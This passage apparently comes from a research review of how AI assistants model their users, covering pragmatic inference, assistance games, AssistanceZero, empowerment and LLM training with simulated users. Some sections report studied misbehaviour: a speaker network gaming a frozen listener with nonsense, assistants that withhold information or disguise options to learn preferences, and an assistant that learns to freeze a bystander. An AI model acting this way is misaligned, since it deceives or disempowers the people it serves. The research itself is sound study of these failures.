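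Not everyone in the teaching condition taught. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who switched between teaching and just doing the task from one step to the next. The pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate if the proportions were the same for everyone, but its accuracy again fell to 90% if they varied between people as they did in the data.

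A drop of ten points would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. The experiment covers one small task and one model of teaching, and the small cooking pilot by Malik and colleagues tended to favour pragmatic inference. For now, the evidence from people gives designers little reason to expect a benefit from pragmatic inference, even with users who are trying to help.

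### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate user model did not improve the pragmatic robot's accuracy. They gave the robot an equal mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the teachers' steps far better than either model alone.

They explain how this can happen with an example that has two goals and three actions. The data contain nine observations:

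| Goal | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model gives each action these frequencies. Another reverses them for the second goal, with B two thirds of the time and C one third. The data are four times as likely under the accurate model as under the inaccurate one. But A and C reveal the goal under both models, so only the three B's test a model's inferences. In the accurate model, B is equally likely under either goal, so the probability of all three correct answers is (½)³, or 0.125. In the inaccurate model, a B makes the second goal twice as likely as the first, so the probability is ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔, or 0.148.

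This example depends on both models wrongly starting from even odds, although the second goal is twice as common in the data. The inaccurate model's error happens to cancel out this second mistake. With the correct starting odds, the accurate model infers better too.

A user model can predict actions poorly and still infer goals well, because Bayes' rule uses only how likely an action is under one goal compared with another. For example, if a model badly misjudges how long people pause, but by the same amount for every goal, its predictions are poor and its inferences are unaffected. A model that gets the pauses right but slightly confuses two goals predicts well but is worse at inferring which goal the user has.

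How bad can the damage get? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the user model can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. Those actions become her most likely choices, while almost identical ones remain very unlikely. Under a smoother assumption, roughly that raising the reward for an option never makes people like it less, they prove a reassuring bound:

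expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the user model

Here c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. The error in the user model is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives a low probability to things people often do.

Hong and colleagues also collected routes from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a network to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, the inferred rewards improved. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's result, because the bound guarantees good inference from a nearly correct model but doesn't determine which of two flawed models will give better inferences.

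The same measure of error helps explain why the pragmatic robot is fragile in the grass example. When grass is allowed, the literal model assigns a probability of one half to a teacher's choice, so its error is log 2, or about 0.7. The pragmatic model assigns zero probability to something a literal person does half the time, so its error is infinite.

### Does a pragmatic assistant leave the user in control?

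Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that Milli and Dragan overlook the user's control over the outcome. They argue that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly than a literal one to what the user does, so she has more influence even if the assistant's model of her is inaccurate. In their block task, the user can get a pragmatic robot to build either shape, but a literal robot that strongly favours the L at the start will always complete an L.

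Their own task shows what this control is worth. Suppose the robot gives the low shape a probability of 0.2, which is also how often people want it, and always makes what it considers the best move. These are the average points:

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 1.6 | 2 |
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, whether or not they teach. The pragmatic robot fails literal people who want an L but put their block at the side, which they do half the time. They could have got the L by putting the block on top, but had no reason to know that. So Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right that the user has more control, and Milli and Dragan are right that a user who doesn't know about it can end up worse off. In this case, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of people teach.

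The reply is stronger when people use the same robot repeatedly. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can work out how it interpreted her move and put the block on top next time. With the literal robot, she can learn nothing useful, because no move would have worked. Milli and Dragan could not have observed this advantage, since their participants never saw what the robots inferred. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested only simulated people, and their proof that one round of reasoning can be enough assumes a perfectly rational teacher. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to let people see both robots' mistakes and try to correct them.

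### Users who are still learning what they want

So far, the user has known her own goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to discover what she likes. She faces four slot machines with unknown odds. In each of 50 rounds, she suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only she sees whether it pays out.

If a robot assumes its user already knows which slot machine is best, it will treat her most frequent suggestion as her preference. Suppose the best machine pays nothing on her first try, and another pays out. She suggests the second machine again, the robot plays it, and they may never return to the best one. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair can get stuck this way, and that a robot can avoid it with most sensible learners by occasionally trying each machine on the user's behalf.

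They trained a recurrent network with PPO to assist each of several simulated learners, then tested it with the others. The wrong user model was therefore a wrong training partner. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance, where each payout is worth 1:

| How the person chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot thinks she already knows | Robot thinks she usually picks the best so far |
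|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the best machine so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| In proportion to the chance that each is best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours machines that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| A near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Four of the five learners would have done better alone than with a robot that modelled them as already knowing what they wanted. A wrong model of *how* they learned could also do harm. For example, a robot trained for the third kind of learner lowered the first kind's reward by 2.18. But some wrong models still help most learners. The robot in the last column helped every learner except the near-optimal one, whom even the correctly trained robot failed to help.

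The simulated person who switches after every loss is a poor gambler, but she was the easiest to help. Her next suggestion always reveals whether the last round paid out, so the robot can do the learning for her. With its help, she came close to the best result any of the learners achieved alone. But her habit was useful only to a robot that had a correct model of it. Chan and colleagues used no human participants, and real people's learning strategies may not match any row of the table.

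### Overconfident listeners

When the AI, rather than the person, has something to communicate, it needs a model of how people interpret messages. A training algorithm will exploit any flaw in that model.

*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* demonstrates this with a speaker network that has to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes. The researchers trained a listener on ordinary descriptions, then froze it and rewarded the speaker whenever the listener was likely to pick the right picture. With a vocabulary of 15 relevant tokens (words or pieces of words), the speaker succeeded 80% of the time with new listeners. With 51,000 tokens, it succeeded 98% of the time with its training listener but 36% of the time with new ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it used related to shapes or colours.

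The speaker learned to use nonsense because the frozen listener was confident about sentences unlike any it had seen. The listener favoured particular pictures when given nonsense, and the speaker learned which nonsense produced which picture. An ideal listener would have been unsure what the nonsense meant, so the speaker would have gained little by using it. Freezing the partner had helped in the experiments on readable teaching, where the student interpreted examples sensibly, but it does not prevent nonsense if the partner also accepts it.

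Training the speaker against the average of 30 separately trained listeners worked better. The listeners agreed about ordinary descriptions but disagreed about nonsense, so averaging removed the reward for nonsense. The gap between old and new listeners closed, and the share of relevant tokens rose to 48%. Simulating a group with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single listener, didn't help because the variants remained confident about the same nonsense.

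All of these listeners were networks, but *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) tested a similar approach with 40 people who had to identify birds from short explanations. Speakers that took the listener into account improved people's accuracy, especially when they concentrated on the head, colours and patterns. However, the researchers picked five species partly because the simulated listeners did well on them, so the study shows that the method can transfer to people but doesn't establish how often it does.

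In an experiment in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), people interpreted an ambiguous message less pragmatically if they thought ChatGPT had written it than if they thought an adult had. They still rated ChatGPT's pragmatic ability highly, so they seem to have doubted its cooperativeness more than its skill. An assistant that relies on users to infer what it leaves unsaid could therefore be misunderstood just because they know it is an AI.

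### When the model favours hiding information

A user model also affects what an assistant lets the user see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which neither the assistant nor the user sees everything. An assistant *interferes with observations* if it gives the user less information than it could have given with an otherwise equivalent action. They prove that an assistant with exactly the user's goals will sometimes do this if the user is Boltzmann-rational.

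In their example, a person has to choose between two settings for a computer command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which setting is better. With the summary, she values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

A perfectly rational person would choose correctly either way, but a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If her rationality coefficient is 1, she picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1, 98% when she values it at 4, and 99.9% when it is worth 7. She therefore gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the best assistant withholds the manual.

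This conclusion depends on the details of the model. With a coefficient of 0.1, the manual earns 2.60 and the summary 2.39, so an assistant that overestimated her rationality would hide information she needed. If she instead made mistakes 5% of the time regardless of the stakes, both would earn 3.8 and the assistant would have no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues plausibly suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the Boltzmann formula has no term for length or complexity and produces the effect only through the size of the stakes.

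In a simulation with five products, also without human participants, Emmons and colleagues varied the user's rationality coefficient from 0.01 to 100. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the products and so made the choice for her, even though it knew less about them than she did. A more rational user could make use of her own information, so hiding products became more harmful. An assistant that underestimated its user's rationality would therefore take over decisions that she could have made well.

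Assuming a literal user can also lead to interference. In another example, a person chooses between two computers that differ in a way she hardly cares about, while the assistant wants to learn about a preference that matters more for later jobs. If she always picks the one she likes better, the assistant learns nothing about that preference from her choice. Its best move is to make one computer look like a different type and see whether she takes it. Emmons and colleagues prove that the person and the assistant can avoid such tricks if both can communicate freely, but note that real communication takes time and sometimes fails.

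### Working out what kind of user it is

An assistant could avoid some of these errors by learning how each user communicates. In simulated language games, *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) found that when speakers reasoned several steps ahead, pragmatic listeners did significantly better than literal ones. An assistant that can recognise such speakers could therefore benefit from interpreting them pragmatically.

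Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models can adapt to how different speakers communicate. A builder receives instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, who both sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks. The natural guess is to fill the gap by copying the last structure. This is always right with Pia but wrong for 8 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The builder can ask a question first, but loses 5 points for doing so. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, so a good builder would soon stop asking Pia and ask Lisa every time she leaves something out.

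None of the three models, all from 2025, came close to this. The table gives the average number of questions in a block of 20 instructions:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1's confidence in its structures reflected the difference. In a separate version without questions, it was 0.6 points lower with Lisa on a four-point scale when instructions were incomplete. Gemini's confidence fell by 0.28 points and Claude's by 0.1. Yet GPT-5.1's lower confidence did not lead it to ask questions when it could.

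People adapted more. In an earlier experiment with the same instructions, 40 of the 80 participants typed at least one question, although nobody answered. They asked on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The difference is modest, but they gained nothing by asking, so the figures probably understate how well they could tell the speakers apart.

When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all three correctly identified Pia as easier to follow. But they incorrectly answered that Lisa left out information more often. Both speakers left out the same amount and differed only in whether the builder could safely fill the gaps. This mistake may help explain why Gemini and Claude questioned both speakers about equally, because a builder that distinguishes the speakers only by how many gaps they leave has no reason to treat any particular gap differently.

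## Direct comparisons of model-free and model-based assistants

An assistant with a flawed user model might still do better than one with no user model. To find out, researchers have to compare the two on the same task.

### Merging in front of another driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), made what they believed was the first comparison of this kind, in a driving simulation. A robot car is in the middle of three lanes. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so it has to move left, and a human driver is coming up behind. The robot does best if it merges in front of her, because she will slow down to make room. A robot that doesn't expect to influence her will always wait for her to pass, which loses time.

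This isn't an assistance game, because the robot has its own reward and isn't trying to help the driver. But like an assistant, it has to predict how a person will respond to its actions.

The driver was simulated. She planned five steps ahead and chose the plan with the highest reward, which was a weighted sum of features such as her distance from other cars, her position in the lane and her progress along the road. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways for the robot to deal with her:

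- **Goal-directed model:** the robot assumes that she maximises a weighted sum of those features, and estimates the weights from her driving by inverse reinforcement learning.
- **Black-box model:** a neural network predicts her next moves from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan, with no assumption that she has goals.
- **Model-free learning:** PPO learns to drive from reward and predicts nothing about her.

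With either kind of model, the robot chooses the plan u that maximises

R(u, f(u))

where R is the robot's own reward and f(u) is the driver's predicted response to the plan. The two methods differ only in f.

Both models started with data from the driver alone on the road. The goal-directed model still did well, because it already gave some weight to avoiding collisions and could therefore predict that she would slow down for another car. The black-box network had no examples of her reacting to another car, so it predicted that she would not slow down, and the robot let her pass.

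Swamy and colleagues then added data in which the robot drove past the other driver at a constant speed. The goal-directed model improved further, but the black-box model didn't, because the driver had reacted only mildly in these encounters. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either, because a robot that never tries to merge gets no data on drivers making room for it. Similarly, an assistant in the two-button game learns nothing from a principal who always presses the same button. The black-box model came close to the goal-directed one only when the researchers gave it examples of ideal merges, and it needed about ten times as much data. PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than the other methods and still scored much lower.

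It is hard to say why PPO did so badly, because it lacked both the car's dynamics (the equations that describe how steering and acceleration move the car) and a model of the driver. The other methods used these equations to plan. The merge needed precise control, which PPO had to learn by adding random noise to its actions. Its low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of steering more than the difficulty of predicting people.

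The goal-directed model also had an unrealistic advantage. The simulated driver planned exactly as the model assumed and weighed exactly the features on the model's list, so only the weights were unknown.

### When the driver breaks the assumptions

To remove this advantage, Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated driver in eight ways. For example, one driver had blind spots and another planned only one step ahead. A third swerved away as soon as the robot turned slightly towards her lane, and an aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot. The researchers left PPO out of these tests because it had done so badly. This is unfortunate, because a model-free learner makes no assumptions about the driver that could be wrong, so it might have had an advantage here.

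The goal-directed model performed better at first with every driver. The black-box model caught up in most cases with more data, but never overtook it. The goal-directed model's predictions weren't necessarily better, though. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than she did, so the robot merged in front of her. The merge was worthwhile over the whole drive but not over the few steps that the robot planned ahead, so the error in the user model happened to compensate for the planner's short horizon.

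Swamy and colleagues expect a black-box model to perform best in general if it has enough of the right data. They also found that the results depend heavily on the task. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind the driver to make her move aside, and almost any prediction led to the right plan.

They also trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The goal-directed model usually performed better. Some of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and the robot earned even more reward with them than with the original driver. The black-box model predicted these drivers poorly because its training data included no one who moved like that.

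### Predicting a house block by block

Laidlaw and colleagues compared model-free and model-based learning in a true assistance game, the Minecraft building task. Model-free training had worked on Woodward and colleagues' small grids, which had only two possible targets. The Minecraft task has more than 10^400 possible houses, and the assistant has over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

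With so many goals, an assistant can't keep a list of them with a probability for each. AssistanceZero instead predicts what belongs in each of the 1,100 cells of the grid. Its recurrent network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

- The *policy head* gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The *value head* estimates the total future reward.
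- The *goal head* gives probabilities for the ten block types, including air, in every cell of the finished house.
- The *human action head* gives probabilities for the human's next action.

AlphaZero needs only the first two. The other two let the search estimate rewards and the human's replies.

Before each move in training, AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations of how the game might continue. At each point in a simulation, it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

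Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history up to that point, Q is the average result of the action in earlier simulations, and π is the policy head's probability. N(h) counts the earlier simulations that chose an action at this point, and N(h, a) counts those that chose a. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried, and c controls how strongly. The program then draws a human action from the human action head, estimates the reward using the goal head, and moves on to the next step. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the value head to estimate the remaining reward.

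Suppose an empty cell has a 70% chance of being wood in the finished house and a 30% chance of being air. Placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities were 40% and 60%, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait. A simulated human action can also change the goal head's predictions, so the search can account for what the assistant might learn by waiting.

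Training adjusts the network to reduce five losses. Two come from AlphaZero and measure the difference between the policy head and the search's choices, and the squared error in the value head. The next two penalise low probabilities given to the true house by the goal head and to the human's actual move by the human action head. The last penalises the goal head for moving far from its earlier predictions, because the goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with this last loss and 18.1% without it.

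### Seven per cent against twenty-seven

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with a simulated human builder, using houses that the assistant hadn't seen in training. Each of the PPO rows below adds a change to the row above it:

| Assistant | Built by the assistant | Human building actions | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
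| Without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| Rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| Extra training on choosing the right block type | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 27.3% | 158 | 80.2% |

This large difference shows the benefit of learning to predict the builder and her goal, and planning with those predictions, over learning only from reward. It doesn't measure the value of having a user model, because both methods trained alongside the same simulated builder and so depended on the same assumptions about people.

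AssistanceZero also received more information than PPO, because the training program used the true house as the correct answer for its goal head at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues tried adding the same goal-prediction task to PPO, but the best version with this task built only 2.8% of the house, so training with the correct answers wasn't enough for PPO. However, PPO's goal predictions could influence its actions only through shared network layers, while AssistanceZero used its predictions directly to calculate rewards. AssistanceZero also trained on about 8.2 million steps of play, compared with 4.9 million for PPO.

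The best PPO assistant had no memory, which is surprising because the task depends on inferring a goal from past actions. AssistanceZero, by contrast, built essentially nothing when the researchers removed its memory. This suggests that PPO's reward signal was too noisy for it to learn how to use a memory. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduced the noise, but it also changed the game. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

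Removing the search after training made no difference to performance, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from extra computation while it is helping someone. The search helped during training by giving the policy head better choices to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a version trained with the goal head but without search, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from planning and how much from learning to predict the true houses.

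The last row also affects how easily a designer could change the assistant's assumptions about users. If the assistant runs on the policy head alone, replacing the human action head has no effect. With search, a new human action head would change the simulated replies but not how the goal head interprets blocks the user has already placed. The goal head learned that interpretation from games with the simulated builder, so changing it would require a new builder and more training.

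### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight ways to simulate the builder. Their data came from five people who built 18 houses in total, half of them with help from an experienced player who couldn't see the plans.

Two of the simulated builders learned purely from reward, one through PPO and one through AlphaZero. Three imitated people, using the games without help, the games with help, or both. The last three used a method called piKL, which searches for moves that earn reward but favours those an imitation model considers likely. The table gives results for the two reward-based builders and for the versions of the others that learned from all the data. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people did:

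| Builder | Error in predicting people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The reward-based builders were too efficient and predicted people badly. The imitator predicted individual moves best, but its small errors accumulated, so it fell behind. The piKL builder predicted people almost as well and worked at nearly their pace.

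The researchers then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each builder and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL builders did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based builders did worst. This is a reason for caution about methods that solve small assistance games exactly, because many of them assume that users make Boltzmann-rational choices, which the PPO builder's training approximates. The choice of training partner also still matters when the assistant has its own learned predictor of human actions.

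### Sixteen people in Minecraft

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained with the piKL builder that had learned from all the data. Sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in an order that varied between participants, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper. They weren't told which assistant they had.

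Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In many comments, they praised how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the other misplaced ones.

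The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the goal, then learned to copy the expert helper. With the simulated builder, it contributed 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero contributed 26%. The human study included no PPO assistant, so its ratings don't compare model-free and model-based assistants. They do show that a user model based on very little human data can produce an assistant that strangers find useful.

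Laidlaw and colleagues say that their assistant also understands pragmatic communication. The claim appears in a caption beside three examples: the assistant digs out a foundation after the human outlines it, completes a roof she has begun, and removes extra blocks after she breaks one. No experiment in the paper or its appendices tests this claim. A survey question about whether the assistant understood people's intentions comes closest, but a literal assistant could also score well on it.

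All three examples have literal explanations. Someone who breaks a block probably thinks it is in the wrong place, whether or not she expects the assistant to learn from this. A literal reading is even more plausible for the simulated builder, because its search assumes the assistant will do nothing and so can't choose a move for what the assistant will infer. The builder's imitation component could still have learned some teaching behaviour from the games in which people had a helper.

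Laidlaw and colleagues already have the assistants needed to investigate this. They trained one with a piKL builder based only on people who had built alone and so had nobody to teach. If that assistant responds to corrections in the same way, the behaviour doesn't depend on the builder having learned to signal.

### Alerts for a busy operator

*Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) tests pragmatic communication more directly. It reverses the usual roles, so the assistant has the information and the user needs it. A human operator oversees four drones, each with six properties such as battery level and altitude. Over seven time steps, between two and four of these 24 properties become critical. The assistant can name the drone and the property, which takes three steps, name only the property, which takes two, or beep, which takes one. It can't report anything else during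 a long message.

The assistant uses the RSA model to predict which property the operator will think of when she hears a message. This determines how much attention, a, she gives each property, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her probability for the property's true value then becomes

new probability = a + (1 − a) · old probability

For example, if she gives the true battery level a probability of 0.2 and a message raises her attention to 0.9, her new probability is 0.92. At each step, the assistant's score is the sum of these probabilities over all the critical properties.

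Das and colleagues compared four versions of the assistant in 800 simulated trials. They varied whether it planned the whole sequence of messages or just the next one, and whether it used the individual operator's beliefs or treated all operators alike. In a regression on the total score, planning the whole sequence had an effect of 0.31, using individual beliefs had an effect of 0.22, and combining them added a further 0.05. These figures suggest that each part is useful by itself and that the two work slightly better together, although Das and colleagues say that success depends crucially on the combination.

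The combination affected the order of the alerts more clearly. Only the full version significantly favoured problems that the operator didn't already know about. In one trial, four properties became critical in quick succession, and the operator was expecting the first two. The simplest version waited one step and then spent the other six fully describing those two problems. The full version covered them with a beep and the word "altitude", which left time to describe a problem she wasn't expecting. The full version scored 12.29 and the simplest scored 9.65.

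The full version's win is unsurprising, because it had access to the simulated operator's beliefs and the future state of every drone, and it searched the possible sequences for the one with the highest score. The more useful result is that a good user model mattered mainly when several problems arose close together. All four versions had some explicit model of the listener, so the study doesn't compare them with a model-free assistant. Das and colleagues wrote the list of messages by hand and tested no human operators.

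### Helping without inferring a goal

Other researchers want assistants to avoid inferring goals. People make mistakes and change their minds, and an assistant that pursues a slightly wrong goal can do harm. An assistant could instead try to increase the user's *empowerment*, which is how much her actions influence what happens next.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure this by the mutual information

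I(a^H; s⁺ | s)

Effective empowerment is the amount of information that the user's action a^H in state s gives an observer about a later state s⁺. If she is locked in a room and ends up in the same place whatever she does, it is 0 bits. If the assistant opens two exits and she uses each half the time, it is 1 bit. If she uses one of them 90% of the time, it is 0.47 bits. Myers and colleagues call it *effective* because it depends on what she actually does, whereas earlier measures were based on what she could do.

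The method estimates it by learning two ways of predicting future states, one that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. The assistant earns reward according to how much knowing the action improves the prediction, and learns from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. It never represents a goal, but it has to learn which states the person's actions tend to lead to.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon,

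√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β is the user's rationality coefficient. High empowerment therefore guarantees that users achieve at least a certain reward on average. The proof assumes that users are Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable, and that users' goals are spread evenly over all states. It doesn't guarantee anything for a particular user, or for a group of users who mostly want the same few things.

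They tested the method in Overcooked with a simulated cook that imitated people. The comparison included an assistant that inferred the cook's reward and an earlier empowerment method that relies on random simulations. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
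| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment performed best in every kitchen. But the reward-inference assistant was a weak baseline, about as good as random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results show that empowerment can work where one form of goal inference fails, but they don't show that it would outperform a strong goal-inferring assistant such as AssistanceZero.

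Maximising the principal's empowerment gives her control over the outcome but leaves her to work out how to use it. In the two-button game, if she presses left for red and right for blue, and the assistant does the opposite of what she intends, she always gets the wrong object. Her choice of button still completely determines which object she gets, so her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as with a perfect assistant. If she can see the result and try again, she can fix the problem by switching buttons, whereas an assistant that ignored the buttons would leave her with no way to get what she wants.

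Inferring a person's goals can also increase their empowerment. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe their pragmatic robot as maximally empowering. In their block task, a person who wants each shape half the time has 1 bit of influence over what the pragmatic robot builds, but 0 bits over what a literal robot builds if it strongly expects an L.

The two aims conflict when a person wants to give up options. Myers and colleagues use the example of a couple who want a child, which will limit where they can go on holiday. An assistant that only tried to preserve their options might get in the way.

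### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code while someone types. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

To create training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely each length of continuation is. They train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next three tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95% and 30%. The first two together have a probability of about 90%, but adding the third lowers this to 27%, so the assistant learns to stop after two.

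Google's Gemma 3 27B simulated the programmer, and an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B made the suggestions. The pair solved 17.6% of 554 competitive programming problems with the empowerment-trained assistant, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative version of the same assistant. These are small models by current standards, so the difference between versions is more informative than the success rates themselves.

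Ellis and colleagues also recruited 18 people, who each used two assistants without knowing which was which. One had the empowerment training, and the other was the untrained model with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens. 78% of participants said they would enjoy the empowerment-trained assistant more in practice. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. Participants tended to prefer the assistant that stopped sooner, but neither assistant had learned to infer goals, so the study doesn't show that empowerment is a better aim than goal inference.

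Even this method depends on predicting the user. The language model that sets the stopping point predicts what a programmer will type next, much as AssistanceZero's human action head predicts what a builder will do next. It does this without a stated goal, but if its predictions are wrong about which parts are predictable, the assistant will stop in the wrong places. The coding assistant's prompt also includes an instruction to try to infer what code the human wants next, so the system still involves some goal inference.

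### What happens to other people

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares how empowerment and goal-inference assistants affect a bystander. In the simulations, a user and a bystander each try to reach changing goals on a 5-by-5 grid, and an assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers trained assistants of each type with PPO and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

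When the assistant could only push boxes next to it, the bystander lost empowerment in 43% of layouts with the empowerment assistant and 49% with the goal-inferring one, not a significant difference. When the assistant could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps, the figures were 27% and 96%. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them.

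The difference may come more from how each assistant modelled the bystander than from whether it inferred a goal. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it allowed for her movements and gave the assistant less reason to freeze her. Neither assistant's reward included the bystander's interests. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the user's and bystander's combined empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant focused only on the user had disempowered the bystander, the combined reward raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

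## Language models trained with simulated users

A conversation with a language model can also be an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper by proposing to train language models this way. Messages would replace block placements, and the goal would be a written task description that the assistant can't see. A second language model would play the user, perhaps after extra training on real chats. A third would read the task description and judge whether the finished conversation had completed the task. A coding version could use a set of tests as the goal and hide some of them from the user as well as the assistant.

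Laidlaw and colleagues expect this assistant to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation, not just its next reply. They also expect it to have less incentive to deceive the user, because a judge with the task description could still tell that the work was unfinished. They did not test the proposal, but other researchers have built training loops with most of the same parts.

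### One training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train small language models using WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Their loop has four steps:

1. A language model reads a real conversation and summarises what the person wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. This summary is the goal.
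2. The simulated user, which sees the goal, writes a message. The assistant, which sees only the conversation, replies. They continue for up to five exchanges.
3. Two more language models, which also see the goal, score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The average of their scores is the reward.
4. The training algorithm makes the assistant's replies more likely if the conversation scored well and less likely if it scored badly.

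The algorithm is called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It runs a group of conversations from the same starting point and gives each one an *advantage*:

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If four conversations score 4, 6, 6 and 8, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The algorithm then makes every reply in the conversation that scored 8 more likely, so an early question is rewarded for the good ending even though it solved nothing when it was asked.

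This is model-free learning, and the explicit user model is the training partner, as it was for the PPO assistant in Minecraft. The judges add assumptions about users, since their ratings determine what counts as satisfying the user. The simulator and the judges are not used after training, so anything the assistant has learned about users is in its weights.

### Learning to ask

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One assistant writes the code immediately, wrongly guessing that she also wants to remove common words like "the". Another asks what she needs. If the reward covers only the next reply, both score zero for correctness because neither has produced correct code.

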